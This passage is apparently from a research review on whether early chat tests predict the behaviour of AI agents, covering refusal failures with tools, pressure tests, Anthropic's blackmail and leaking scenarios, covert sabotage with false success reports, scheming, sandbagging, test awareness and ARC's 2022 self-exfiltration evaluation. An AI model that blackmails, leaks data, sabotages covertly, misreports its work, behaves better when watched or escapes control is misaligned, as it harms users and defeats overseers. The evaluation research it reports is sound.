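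None of these studies compared a 2022 model's answers with the behaviour of its successors. They mostly compare a model's words with its own behaviour at about the same time. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers matched the behaviour of other current models about as well as its own, which suggests that a weak forecast loses little accuracy when applied to another model from the same period. We can't tell whether it would still hold after four years of new training data and deliberate corrections, because nobody kept the answers needed to check.

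The studies also give little reason to doubt the other evidence a tester could have recorded in conversation. If a chatbot insults a polite user, or gives up a correct answer because someone pushes, the tester can observe that behavior directly without relying on what the chatbot says about itself.

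## Whether good conduct in conversation carries over to tool use

Watching what a chatbot does avoids the weakness of questionnaires, but it shows only how the model behaves in chat. A record of chat conduct from 2022 would help to forecast what later agents do only if a model behaves in roughly the same way once it has tools. Several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by asking models for something harmful and counting how often they refused. Such tests show whether a disposition trained in conversation persists when the model can use tools, but they do not measure harm that a model starts itself.

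### What tools do to refusals

The cleanest comparison comes from Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave harmful requests to eight models whose parameters anyone can download. The requests came from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks that have matching tools. The researchers kept each request fixed and changed its surroundings in steps:

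1. The model answered in plain text, with no tools.
2. The instructions described the model as an agent, but it still had no tools.
3. The model could see the tools, but the instructions told it to answer in ordinary prose.
4. The instructions told it to act.

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Showing the models the tools lowered the refusal rate of all eight, and telling them to act lowered it further. From the first step to the last, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 12B and by 84.4 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which went from refusing 94.1% of the requests to refusing 9.6%. Seeing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, depending on the model, but the agent instructions in that version still encouraged tool calls. When the researchers removed that encouragement, the share was 23% to 62%.

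Also, models that refused more often in chat did not reliably refuse more often when told to act. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 refused almost equally often in chat, at 97.1% and 96.8%, but refused 53.7% and 29.5% of the time when told to act. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates is only about 0.24, which could easily be chance with so few models.

Rodríguez and colleagues used a judging model to score the chat replies, but scored the tool runs by checking whether the model had called one of the relevant tools. That difference may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 94% to 10%.

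### How much a chat refusal predicts

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, posed each request as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus more pressure in the wording. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Ordinary code checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected patient data. Five models each received 384 harmful requests per version.

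The five models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, they made a forbidden call on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The extra pressure raised that rate for two models, left it unchanged for two and slightly lowered it for the fifth.

Those figures leave out the requests that a model did not refuse in chat. The published rates are enough to work out what happened to these requests, which gives a fairer idea of how well chat results predict conduct in tool use.

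| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after a chat refusal | Forbidden call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

All five models made fewer forbidden calls on the requests they had refused in chat. The difference is large for Llama but could be chance for Command R. So chat conduct gives some indication of how a model will treat a particular request. It is much less useful for judging which model is safer, since Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make a forbidden call afterwards.

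Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. A chat test cannot measure how readily a model uses tools, which matters a great deal. Adding safety reminders to the company's instructions cut the rate of forbidden calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

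The versions with tools named them, so the wording changed along with the access to tools. Gupta and colleagues therefore cannot attribute the whole gap to the tools. The stepwise design of Rodríguez and colleagues deals with part of this problem, because the original request stayed the same throughout.

### Why refusals weaken

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new prompt's position along that direction is a single number, which serves as a signal for refusal.

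The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weak signal also predicted forbidden calls. When a prompt that led to a forbidden call was compared with one that did not, the signal was weaker for the prompt that led to the call 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then restored the signal to its chat level and ran the prompts again. If the weaker signal explained the whole gap, the forbidden calls should have disappeared. Restoring it stopped 13% of them in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, though the Gemma figure rests on only about 40 calls. Most of these calls stopped because the model no longer used any tool, and at least 80% of the calls the models still made were forbidden. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, and in four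 models it explains only a minority of the failures. The signal is a single number that summarizes a network crudely, so other parts of the refusal process may account for some of the rest.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models still registered harm when they had tools. A direction derived from chat alone could also separate harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting. But the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused in that setting. At the same signal strength, models that refused in chat often complied when they had tools, especially if the signal was weak. The researchers could not tell which stage of training had caused this.

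Tool use may also weaken refusals gradually over the course of a task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools, across three sets of safety tests. The researchers suggest that the original request becomes less prominent in the model's input as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. The conversations in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study were short, so this effect had little chance to appear.

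### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse and comply in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored the final reply and the tool calls separately in 17,420 runs. It tested six leading models of the time as agents in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. (Mahajan and colleagues' similarly titled study of models' values is unrelated.) Every run included tools, so the study cannot show what adding them changed, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as if it could.

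When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. The equivalent rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. Even when the instructions stressed safety, there were 219 such runs across the six models, about 5% of the total. In some of its failures, GPT-5.2 masked private details in its reply while passing the real ones to a tool. In one run, Claude recognised that the request was an attempt to get round its safety rules but still tried to read four confidential credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper.

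Some of these cases are milder than they sound. The simulated tools returned everything they held, and in four of the six fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model could therefore have been marked down for looking up a record even if it then realised what it was and declined to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that in a real system the query would already have run, which is a fair point about damage but a weaker one about what the model is inclined to do.

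Overall scores also depended on how often models used tools. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch in seven smaller models that could fetch a web page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for harmful requests. Mistral 7B showed the opposite mismatch. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, far less often than any other model, so it would have ranked as the safest of the seven by tool calls alone. But 67% of its responses were harmful, because it usually answered from what it had learned in training.

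### What this does to the case for early chat tests

These results weaken the argument that chat tests in 2022 would have forecast how agents behave. If the same model can refuse 94% of harmful requests in chat and 10% with tools, a chat score is a poor basis for predicting what its successors will do with tools years later. The per-request figures from Gupta and colleagues show that the forecast would still have been better than nothing. They also support treating bad conduct in chat as a warning, since every model made more forbidden calls on requests it had not refused. But even on those requests, the models made no forbidden call 38% to 86% of the time.

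The results weaken the reassurance from chat red teaming just as much. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that, by one measure, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to provoke into harmful responses. This was useful to anyone releasing a chatbot, but it gave little reason to expect the same models to behave well with access to a browser or a bank account. Someone who dismisses early chat tests because conversation does not predict action cannot also cite good results from chat red teaming as evidence that the models were safe to turn into agents.

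Chat tests remain direct evidence about products that only chat, as most did in 2022.

### Harm that nobody requested

A model that helps malicious users more readily when it has tools is not necessarily more likely to start a harm itself, so refusal tests leave a large gap in the argument. Two studies come closer to testing whether models start harms themselves, but neither settles whether a model's conduct in chat could have predicted the results.

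Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested LLM agents with ordinary requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. In one example, the user wanted to move $2,000. Without tools, the model declined and cited the limit. With tools, it made two $1,000 transfers, although nobody had suggested splitting the payment. The user did want the money moved, so this resembles getting round a restriction to finish a job.

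Across five types of request, Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs with tools, and Mistral 7B in 0% to 76%. Yu and colleagues report no such violations without tools, but the models could not have broken a transfer limit without a tool for transferring money. The fair comparison is with the models' advice in text. Llama never advised breaking the rules, while Mistral did in up to 18% of cases for some types of request, contrary to the paper's summary that both models complied perfectly. Llama's change from faultless advice to frequent violations is still striking, but the evidence covers only one banking task and two fairly old models.

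*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would cause harm that nobody wanted. Each of its 979 scenarios gave a model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. Whenever the model used the safe tool correctly, the software returned an error and explained that the model was not at fault. The model could keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. Up to 12 messages then increased the pressure, for example with tighter deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the model.

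The 12 models used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings about their consequences, the average rose to 64.2%.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
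| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The first three models avoided harm much more reliably when the tool's name made the danger obvious. Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment. This weakness is a problem for chat tests because harmful requests in chat are usually obvious from their wording. A model could score well by responding to alarming words and still do damage when the same action has a neutral name.

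The rates do not measure how often these models would cause harm in normal use, because the safe tool never worked, a scenario could last up to 156 turns, and a single use of the harmful tool counted as a failure. Comparing the rates with and without pressure is more useful. Across all 12 models, the ranking without pressure is a fair guide to the ranking under pressure, with a rank correlation of about 0.64. The scoring guarantees some of that agreement, because a model that failed before the pressure began also counted as failing under pressure. Even so, the test without pressure was a very poor guide to how Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved under pressure.

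When asked, the models said in more than 99% of scenarios that the harmful tool was not allowed. This fits the other evidence that models' statements about themselves predict their conduct poorly. But Sehwag and colleagues did not measure whether the models lied, insulted or flattered people in ordinary chat. None of these studies compared harm a model started in conversation with harm the same model started with tools, which is the comparison most needed to make the case for early testing.

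### Whether training in chat changes conduct with tools

Training experiments give better reason to think that conduct in conversation and conduct in tool use have a common source. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. Afterward, three models called the tool less often for harmful requests they had not seen, with drops of 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and still used it for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four lost much of their ordinary tool use or began to malfunction. The researchers trained each model only once, so this is evidence that the effect can happen, but not that it is reliable.

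Anthropic found a similar effect for harm that nobody requested. *Teaching Claude Why* measured how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful option, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research, in three fictional situations. Before the new training, the average rate was 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down a very similar temptation reduced it only to 15%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations reduced it to about 1%. In those conversations, the assistant used no tools and gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself.

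That is good evidence that something in a model shapes both its advice and its actions. But the researchers changed the model's training and then measured its actions, without first using its advice to predict them, so the result does not show that a tester could have spotted the problem in chat beforehand. It does suggest that a chat test would be more informative if it asked a model to advise people in difficult situations than if it only counted how often the model refused obviously harmful requests.

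## What record was lost, and what can be rebuilt

An old chat test is useful today mainly as a baseline, an early measurement that researchers can repeat on later models. A few such tests exist, including the 180 inputs from pleasant conversations that Dinan and colleagues gave to chatbots in 2021, which researchers can still use to test whether a chatbot is offensive to friendly users. There seems to be no comparable series starting in 2021 or 2022 for worse harms, such as deceiving a user or resisting a shutdown. How much researchers lost depends on what such a test could have measured at the time and on how many of the old models they can still run.

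### What a usable baseline needs

Researchers need to test successive models with the same prompts, settings and grading. They also need to know whether each model understood the situation. Otherwise a rise in harmful behaviour could mean that newer models are more willing to cause harm, or only that they are better at noticing the opportunity.

Suppose a model reads a company's emails, which show that a manager plans to replace it and has a secret. The test counts how often the model threatens to expose the secret. An early model connects the two facts in only 10% of runs and makes the threat in 8% of all runs. If it makes the threat only when it connects the facts, it does so in 80% of the runs where it connects them. A later model connects the facts every time and makes the threat in 80% of runs. The overall rate has risen from 8% to 80%, but the two models are equally inclined to blackmail.

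The example assumes that the early model never makes the threat by accident. Without that assumption, the overall rate is

*r* = *u* × *d* + (1 − *u*) × *a*

where *u* is the share of runs in which the model understands, *d* is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *a* is its rate in the others. If the early model blundered into something that looked like a threat in 5% of the runs it did not understand, *d* would be (0.08 − 0.045) / 0.1, or 35%. The later model would then be more than twice as inclined to blackmail. When understanding is rare, a small error in *a* changes the answer a great deal.

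A model that rarely understands the emails also produces few useful runs. In 100 runs, the early model would understand them in about 10, and threats in 8 of those 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Estimating the rate to within about eight points would take 1,000 runs. Testers can estimate *u* by asking the model about the emails in separate conversations, much as KnownLieBench did with the refund policy.

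### Deception tests on GPT-3 and its successors

The closest thing to a baseline for the models of 2022 is a study from July 2023, *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*. Hagendorff (2023) gave the same short stories to ten models, including several of OpenAI's GPT models and two open models from 2022, BLOOM and Google's FLAN-T5. In one story, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive object. The model is told that it wants to prevent the theft and is asked which room it would point out. A companion set of stories tests whether the model understands false beliefs by asking where someone who has received false directions will look.

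GPT-4 misled the burglar in 98% to 100% of the simpler stories, and ChatGPT in 90% to 98%. Averaged over the simpler and harder stories, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from late 2022, chose the deceptive option 63% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 XL 50%. Each story offered two options, so GPT-2 XL's score is what guessing would produce and doesn't show a tendency to deceive.

Hagendorff also treats text-davinci-003's score as chance level, which is a little too dismissive, since 63% on 960 questions is more than guessing alone would give. If the model deceived whenever it understood a story and guessed otherwise, it understood about a quarter of them.

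Results on the companion stories suggest that lack of understanding was the main obstacle. BLOOM answered 55% of them correctly and FLAN-T5 46%, compared with 95% to 99% for GPT-4. Models that understood false beliefs better also tended to deceive more on the simpler stories, but the correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten models.

This is good evidence for one part of the case that testing was premature. A deception test that depended on working out what someone else believed would mostly have measured confusion in a GPT-3 model. The evidence has little bearing on insults or flattery, which do not require a model to track anyone's beliefs. It also has little bearing on whether a model is inclined to deceive, because the prompt gave the model the aim of misleading the burglar. When ChatGPT objected that it would not assist with illegal activities, Hagendorff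 added an instruction to begin the reply with "I would", which removed the one sign of reluctance.

### Whether more capable models misbehave more

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had trouble separating the ability to scheme from the inclination to scheme in more recent models. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports results for models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on a set of tests first published in December 2024. More capable models schemed more often on average, but the results varied widely, and some schemed less than their predecessors on particular tasks.

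In one version of the tests, the prompt told the model to pursue its goal above everything else. Apollo's researchers had expected this to override the model's own inclinations, so that the result would measure only ability, but they no longer think so. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may just be less willing. They regard only one version as a clean measure of propensity. In that version, the prompt gives no goal, and the test checks whether the model deliberately does badly on a quiz to avoid having its abilities removed.

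A comparison between two versions of Claude Opus 4 is easier to interpret. In the tests without the strong push, the released version schemed about half as often as an earlier version that Apollo had examined before release. The two versions probably had similar abilities, so the drop is more likely to reflect a change in disposition. With the strong push, there was no significant difference. A good baseline makes such comparisons possible, though this one covers only a short stretch of one model's development.

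Apollo also had to keep changing the tests. In one scenario, a model could overwrite its successor by copying a file, but newer models noticed that the successor's file was too small to contain a real model. Others noticed implausible dates. The researchers fixed these flaws, which made the scenarios more convincing, but later models then took a slightly different test.

The largest study of trends is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It covers 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, each of which gave the model a chance to do something that people would not want. For example, an assistant that picked out important messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant, and a spam filter could misfile a security alert about AI.

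The researchers varied 12 features of these workplaces independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model that plans how to achieve its goals. These included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its values and those of the people in charge. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

Järviniemi and colleagues then measured how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. They preferred this to comparing raw rates because a raw rate has too many possible explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may just avoid interfering with anything people have set up. Comparing its behaviour with and without a threat separates these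 explanations more directly.

The strategic features explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features, and their share did not clearly change with capability. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of values. This effect was largest in the Claude 4.5 models, especially when a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

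The study's weakest group consists of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and three Llama models from Meta, all released in 2024 or 2025. The researchers ranked models mainly by time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The study therefore covers about a year and a half of releases and includes no chat models from 2022.

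If sensitivity to threats changed little as models improved, a test of an early model would have been a fair guide to later ones. But Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident in their comparisons between models than in their results for individual models, because the models differ so much in ability, training and awareness of being tested. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them until some appeared. They tried each revision on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenario, to avoid tuning the tests to one model or one explanation.

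### The blackmail test and what happened to it

The best-known rates come from a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the assistant down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the story so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to protect the goal in its prompt. In a second scenario, nothing threatened the model, but a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential documents. Each rate comes from 100 runs.

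| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Leaked the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 44% |

The range of 79% to 96% that press and researchers often quote covers only the worst of the 16 models. The low rates are harder to interpret. They count every run, whether or not the model had worked out what the emails meant, so GPT-4o's 15% could reflect reluctance or a failure to see the opportunity. The researchers had also adjusted the story to draw misbehaviour from two particular Claude models, and a different story might have drawn more from GPT-4o. Qwen3 rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked the documents in three runs out of four, so one low rate is weak evidence that a model is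 generally safe.

In the control runs, where the emails contained neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Something in the situation therefore caused the behaviour, but the controls do not show whether the models were acting to preserve themselves, to finish their assigned job or to play along with a dramatic story.

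By 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 still did so in 94%. The rate for Claude models fell after Anthropic changed its safety training in response to the Claude 4 models failing the test. Anthropic reports a perfect score for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those perfect scores mean different things. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no other released models, on invented scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on, a difference the blackmail test could no longer detect.

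Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same result. Training on scenarios similar to the tests, with replies that explained the ethical reasons for refusing, cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 3%. Anthropic reports that training directly on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader held-out assessment. The researchers concluded that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A baseline therefore stays valid only while developers keep the test, and anything close to it, out of training.

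Once models no longer show harmful behavior on a test, researchers look for new tests. In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2026, a model objects that removing certain internal features from an AI system would harm the system's ability to report on itself, then works on a fictional research project to remove them. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the key file with zeros and reported that the work had succeeded. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them.

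Several Claude models that no longer blackmail also interfered in this scenario, though they told the team. Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. The new rates don't continue the old series, because the scenario is different and the researchers developed it partly by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 20 runs, Gemini's rate of covert sabotage could be from about 34% to 74%.

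### Which old models people can still run

A developer that still has an old model's weights (its parameters) can run new tests on it at any time. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for models used heavily inside the company from then on.

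The models in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study fall outside both groups, since the company released its first Claude model to the public in 2023. Anthropic may have kept them anyway, but its promise doesn't show whether it did.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it, using a standard procedure, and keeps the answers. Nobody kept a series like this in 2022, but the interviews record what models say about themselves, which has been a poor guide to what they do.

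Outsiders are worse off because they need the company to keep running a model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number it offers. The dates below apply to the companies' own services, and some cloud providers set different dates.

| Model | Why it matters for comparisons | End of ordinary access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and its successors up to text-davinci-003 | OpenAI's main text models of 2021 and 2022 | 4 January 2024 |
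| Claude 1 | Anthropic's first public model | 6 November 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In the weakest group of the UK study | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Blackmailed in 96% of runs | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained on scenarios like the blackmail test | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | In the strongest group of the UK study | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | In the weakest group of the UK study | 14 January 2027 |

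Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it and researchers can apply for API access. Outsiders can therefore still check its 51% blackmail rate, but not Opus 4's 96% rate. Anthropic hopes eventually to make other old models available again but has not committed to doing so.

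The UK study shows how quickly a baseline can disappear. Anthropic has already retired six of the eight Claude models in the study and will retire a seventh in January 2027, according to its *Model deprecations*. Järviniemi and colleagues published their code and transcripts, so others can run the same test on new models, but they will soon be able to repeat it on few of the original 23. Only four of those, three from Meta and one from OpenAI, have weights that anyone can download.

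OpenAI's retirements follow a similar pattern. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces the company's email, lists GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated computers to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but its retirement policy contains no promise to preserve weights. In July 2026 the company announced free use of its best models for 100,000 academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the offer does not include access to weights and training data, a central request from researchers who study AI itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

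The problem also affects biomedical research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication or had already passed. Of 63 papers that used GPT-3, 32 appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

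Someone repeating a test can also get a different model without noticing. When OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models, it explained in *GPT-4 API general availability* that software using the main model's old name, davinci, would automatically be switched to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek has used one model name continuously since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

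Test settings can also disappear. Hagendorff turned off the random choice between possible next words, so each model gave its highest-scoring answer. Anthropic's current models don't support that setting, so nobody can repeat his test on them exactly.

### Rebuilding part of the record

Researchers can still run older models whose weights are public. BLOOM, which an international research collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. The largest of Meta's OPT models, from the same year, is a similar size. Both are plain language models, so a researcher could turn either into a chatbot with a written prompt, as DeepMind did with Gopher, and then test whether it insults, flatters or falsely reassures a friendly user.

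Anthropic published much of the human feedback it collected in 2022, and a researcher could train BLOOM or OPT further on it to imitate an assistant of that year more closely. Everything in the resulting model would date from 2022 or earlier. Testing it could show whether the training methods of the time tended to produce a given behaviour, but not how often Anthropic's own assistant behaved that way, because it would be a different model with its own faults.

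METR has already tested old models for capability. Its 2025 comparison of time horizons went back to GPT-2, from 2019, and produced a trend covering six years. Capability is easier to test in an old model because a program either works or doesn't. Even so, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by then, so outsiders had to use a replacement. Conduct is harder to reconstruct because it depends more on the prompts and filters around a product, which companies seldom publish.

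Researchers can also regrade old conversations. Ganguli and colleagues published their 38,961 attacks, and a modern model could mark the replies in which the assistant went beyond what the worker had asked for. The workers always kept the more harmful of two replies, so the measured rate of harm would need correcting. If a single reply is harmful with probability *p*, the worse of two independent replies is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If 4% of the kept replies to harmless opening messages were harmful, the rate for a single reply would be about 2%. The correction works only for opening replies, because later messages respond to the reply the worker kept.

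The conversations from the same year in which workers asked for ordinary help are a better source, because the users were friendly and Anthropic published both replies from each comparison. The first batch has about 44,000 comparisons, or some 88,000 replies. If one in a thousand contained an unprovoked insult or dangerous advice, a grader would have roughly 88 cases to study. But the public files do not show which model wrote each reply, so the results would describe a mixture of models and could not be used to track changes from one model to the next.

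Regrading old conversations cannot reliably separate lies from mistakes, because a transcript alone doesn't let graders test what the model knew. These conversations can therefore provide a fair record of rudeness and bad advice, and perhaps of flattery, but only a poor record of deception.

### Why newer models cannot stand in for old ones

A small new model may be a poor substitute for an old one that researchers no longer have, even if the two have about the same ability, because the new one was trained on different text. Since 2022, people have published a great deal about chatbots, including detailed accounts of tests the chatbots failed, and training on text about AI can change how a model behaves.

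Anthropic now thinks its Claude 4 models, whose safety training had been mostly chat, responded to the blackmail prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story, drawing on what they had learned about AI characters from their initial training text. Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

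If stories about good AI can lower the rate, stories about bad AI can presumably raise it, as Tice and colleagues found with small models. A 2026 model's score therefore reflects four more years of these stories as well as any change in its abilities. Because of this problem, Anthropic's researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had finished their initial training before the blackmail study came out.

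The UK study found a trace of the same problem. Many published alignment tests tell models to write their reasoning under a particular label. Researchers had suspected that models learn to associate the label with tests and act differently when they see it. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the label and found that it slightly affected the most capable group of models.

Recognising a test can change the result much more. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and in real use in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real. Overall, it blackmailed in between 16% and 30% of runs, depending on what it did when it gave no verdict. Without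 the notice, the threat of replacement had led to blackmail in at least 86% of runs.

A model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour, so these figures do not prove that suspicion made Opus 4 behave better. They do show that asking a model to consider whether it is being tested can cut a measured rate by more than half. If a later model considers this without being asked, its rate could fall for the same reason, which would look like an improvement in its disposition.

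A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave well. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the causes of such suspicion were hard to predict. An open conflict of values between the model and its users at most doubled the odds that a Claude 4.5 model would mention being tested, though the researchers had expected a strong effect.

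A model needs some ability both to understand a scenario and to suspect that it is a test, so the easiest models to interpret are those that could follow a story but seldom questioned it. GPT-3 models were probably too weak to follow complicated stories, and the latest models often suspect a test. The models in between date from about 2023 to 2025. Apollo Research found that the leading models of spring 2025 mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of runs. Developers have now retired most of the closed models from those years or set a date to do so.

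## What an early test involved, cost and offered

An early test can work and still be a poor use of people's time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, provides a real case to judge by. In 2022 it began testing whether language models could gain power without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the project. Her team later became METR, the organisation that measures models' time horizons.

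### A text game with a person as the world

In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) advertised in July for three to ten contractors to join a team of three or four. They would run each test as a text-based game in which the model tried to gain money and copy itself, and a contractor described what happened after each action.

A hiring post by the Alignment Research Center from the same year explains the procedure:

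1. The team worked out what a model would have to do to gain power. On one route, it would get its own parameters out of the developer's computers by hacking or by tricking someone, earn money through work or crime, rent servers and start more copies there.
2. At each step of a task, the model wrote several possible next actions.
3. Contractors rated these actions, added their own, and noted which ability or difficulty the step brought out.
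4. A person or the model chose one action, and the game moved on. The model could also hand part of the task to another copy of itself.

Barnes asked the contractors to look for steps that were essential to the plan and very hard for current models, whatever prompt or scaffold they had. Someone would then argue that the model could get round the step, or could manage it with a better prompt, more training or a helper program. For example, if a model could not open an email account because the sign-up page required proof that the visitor was human, someone might point out that the model could pay a person to open the account.

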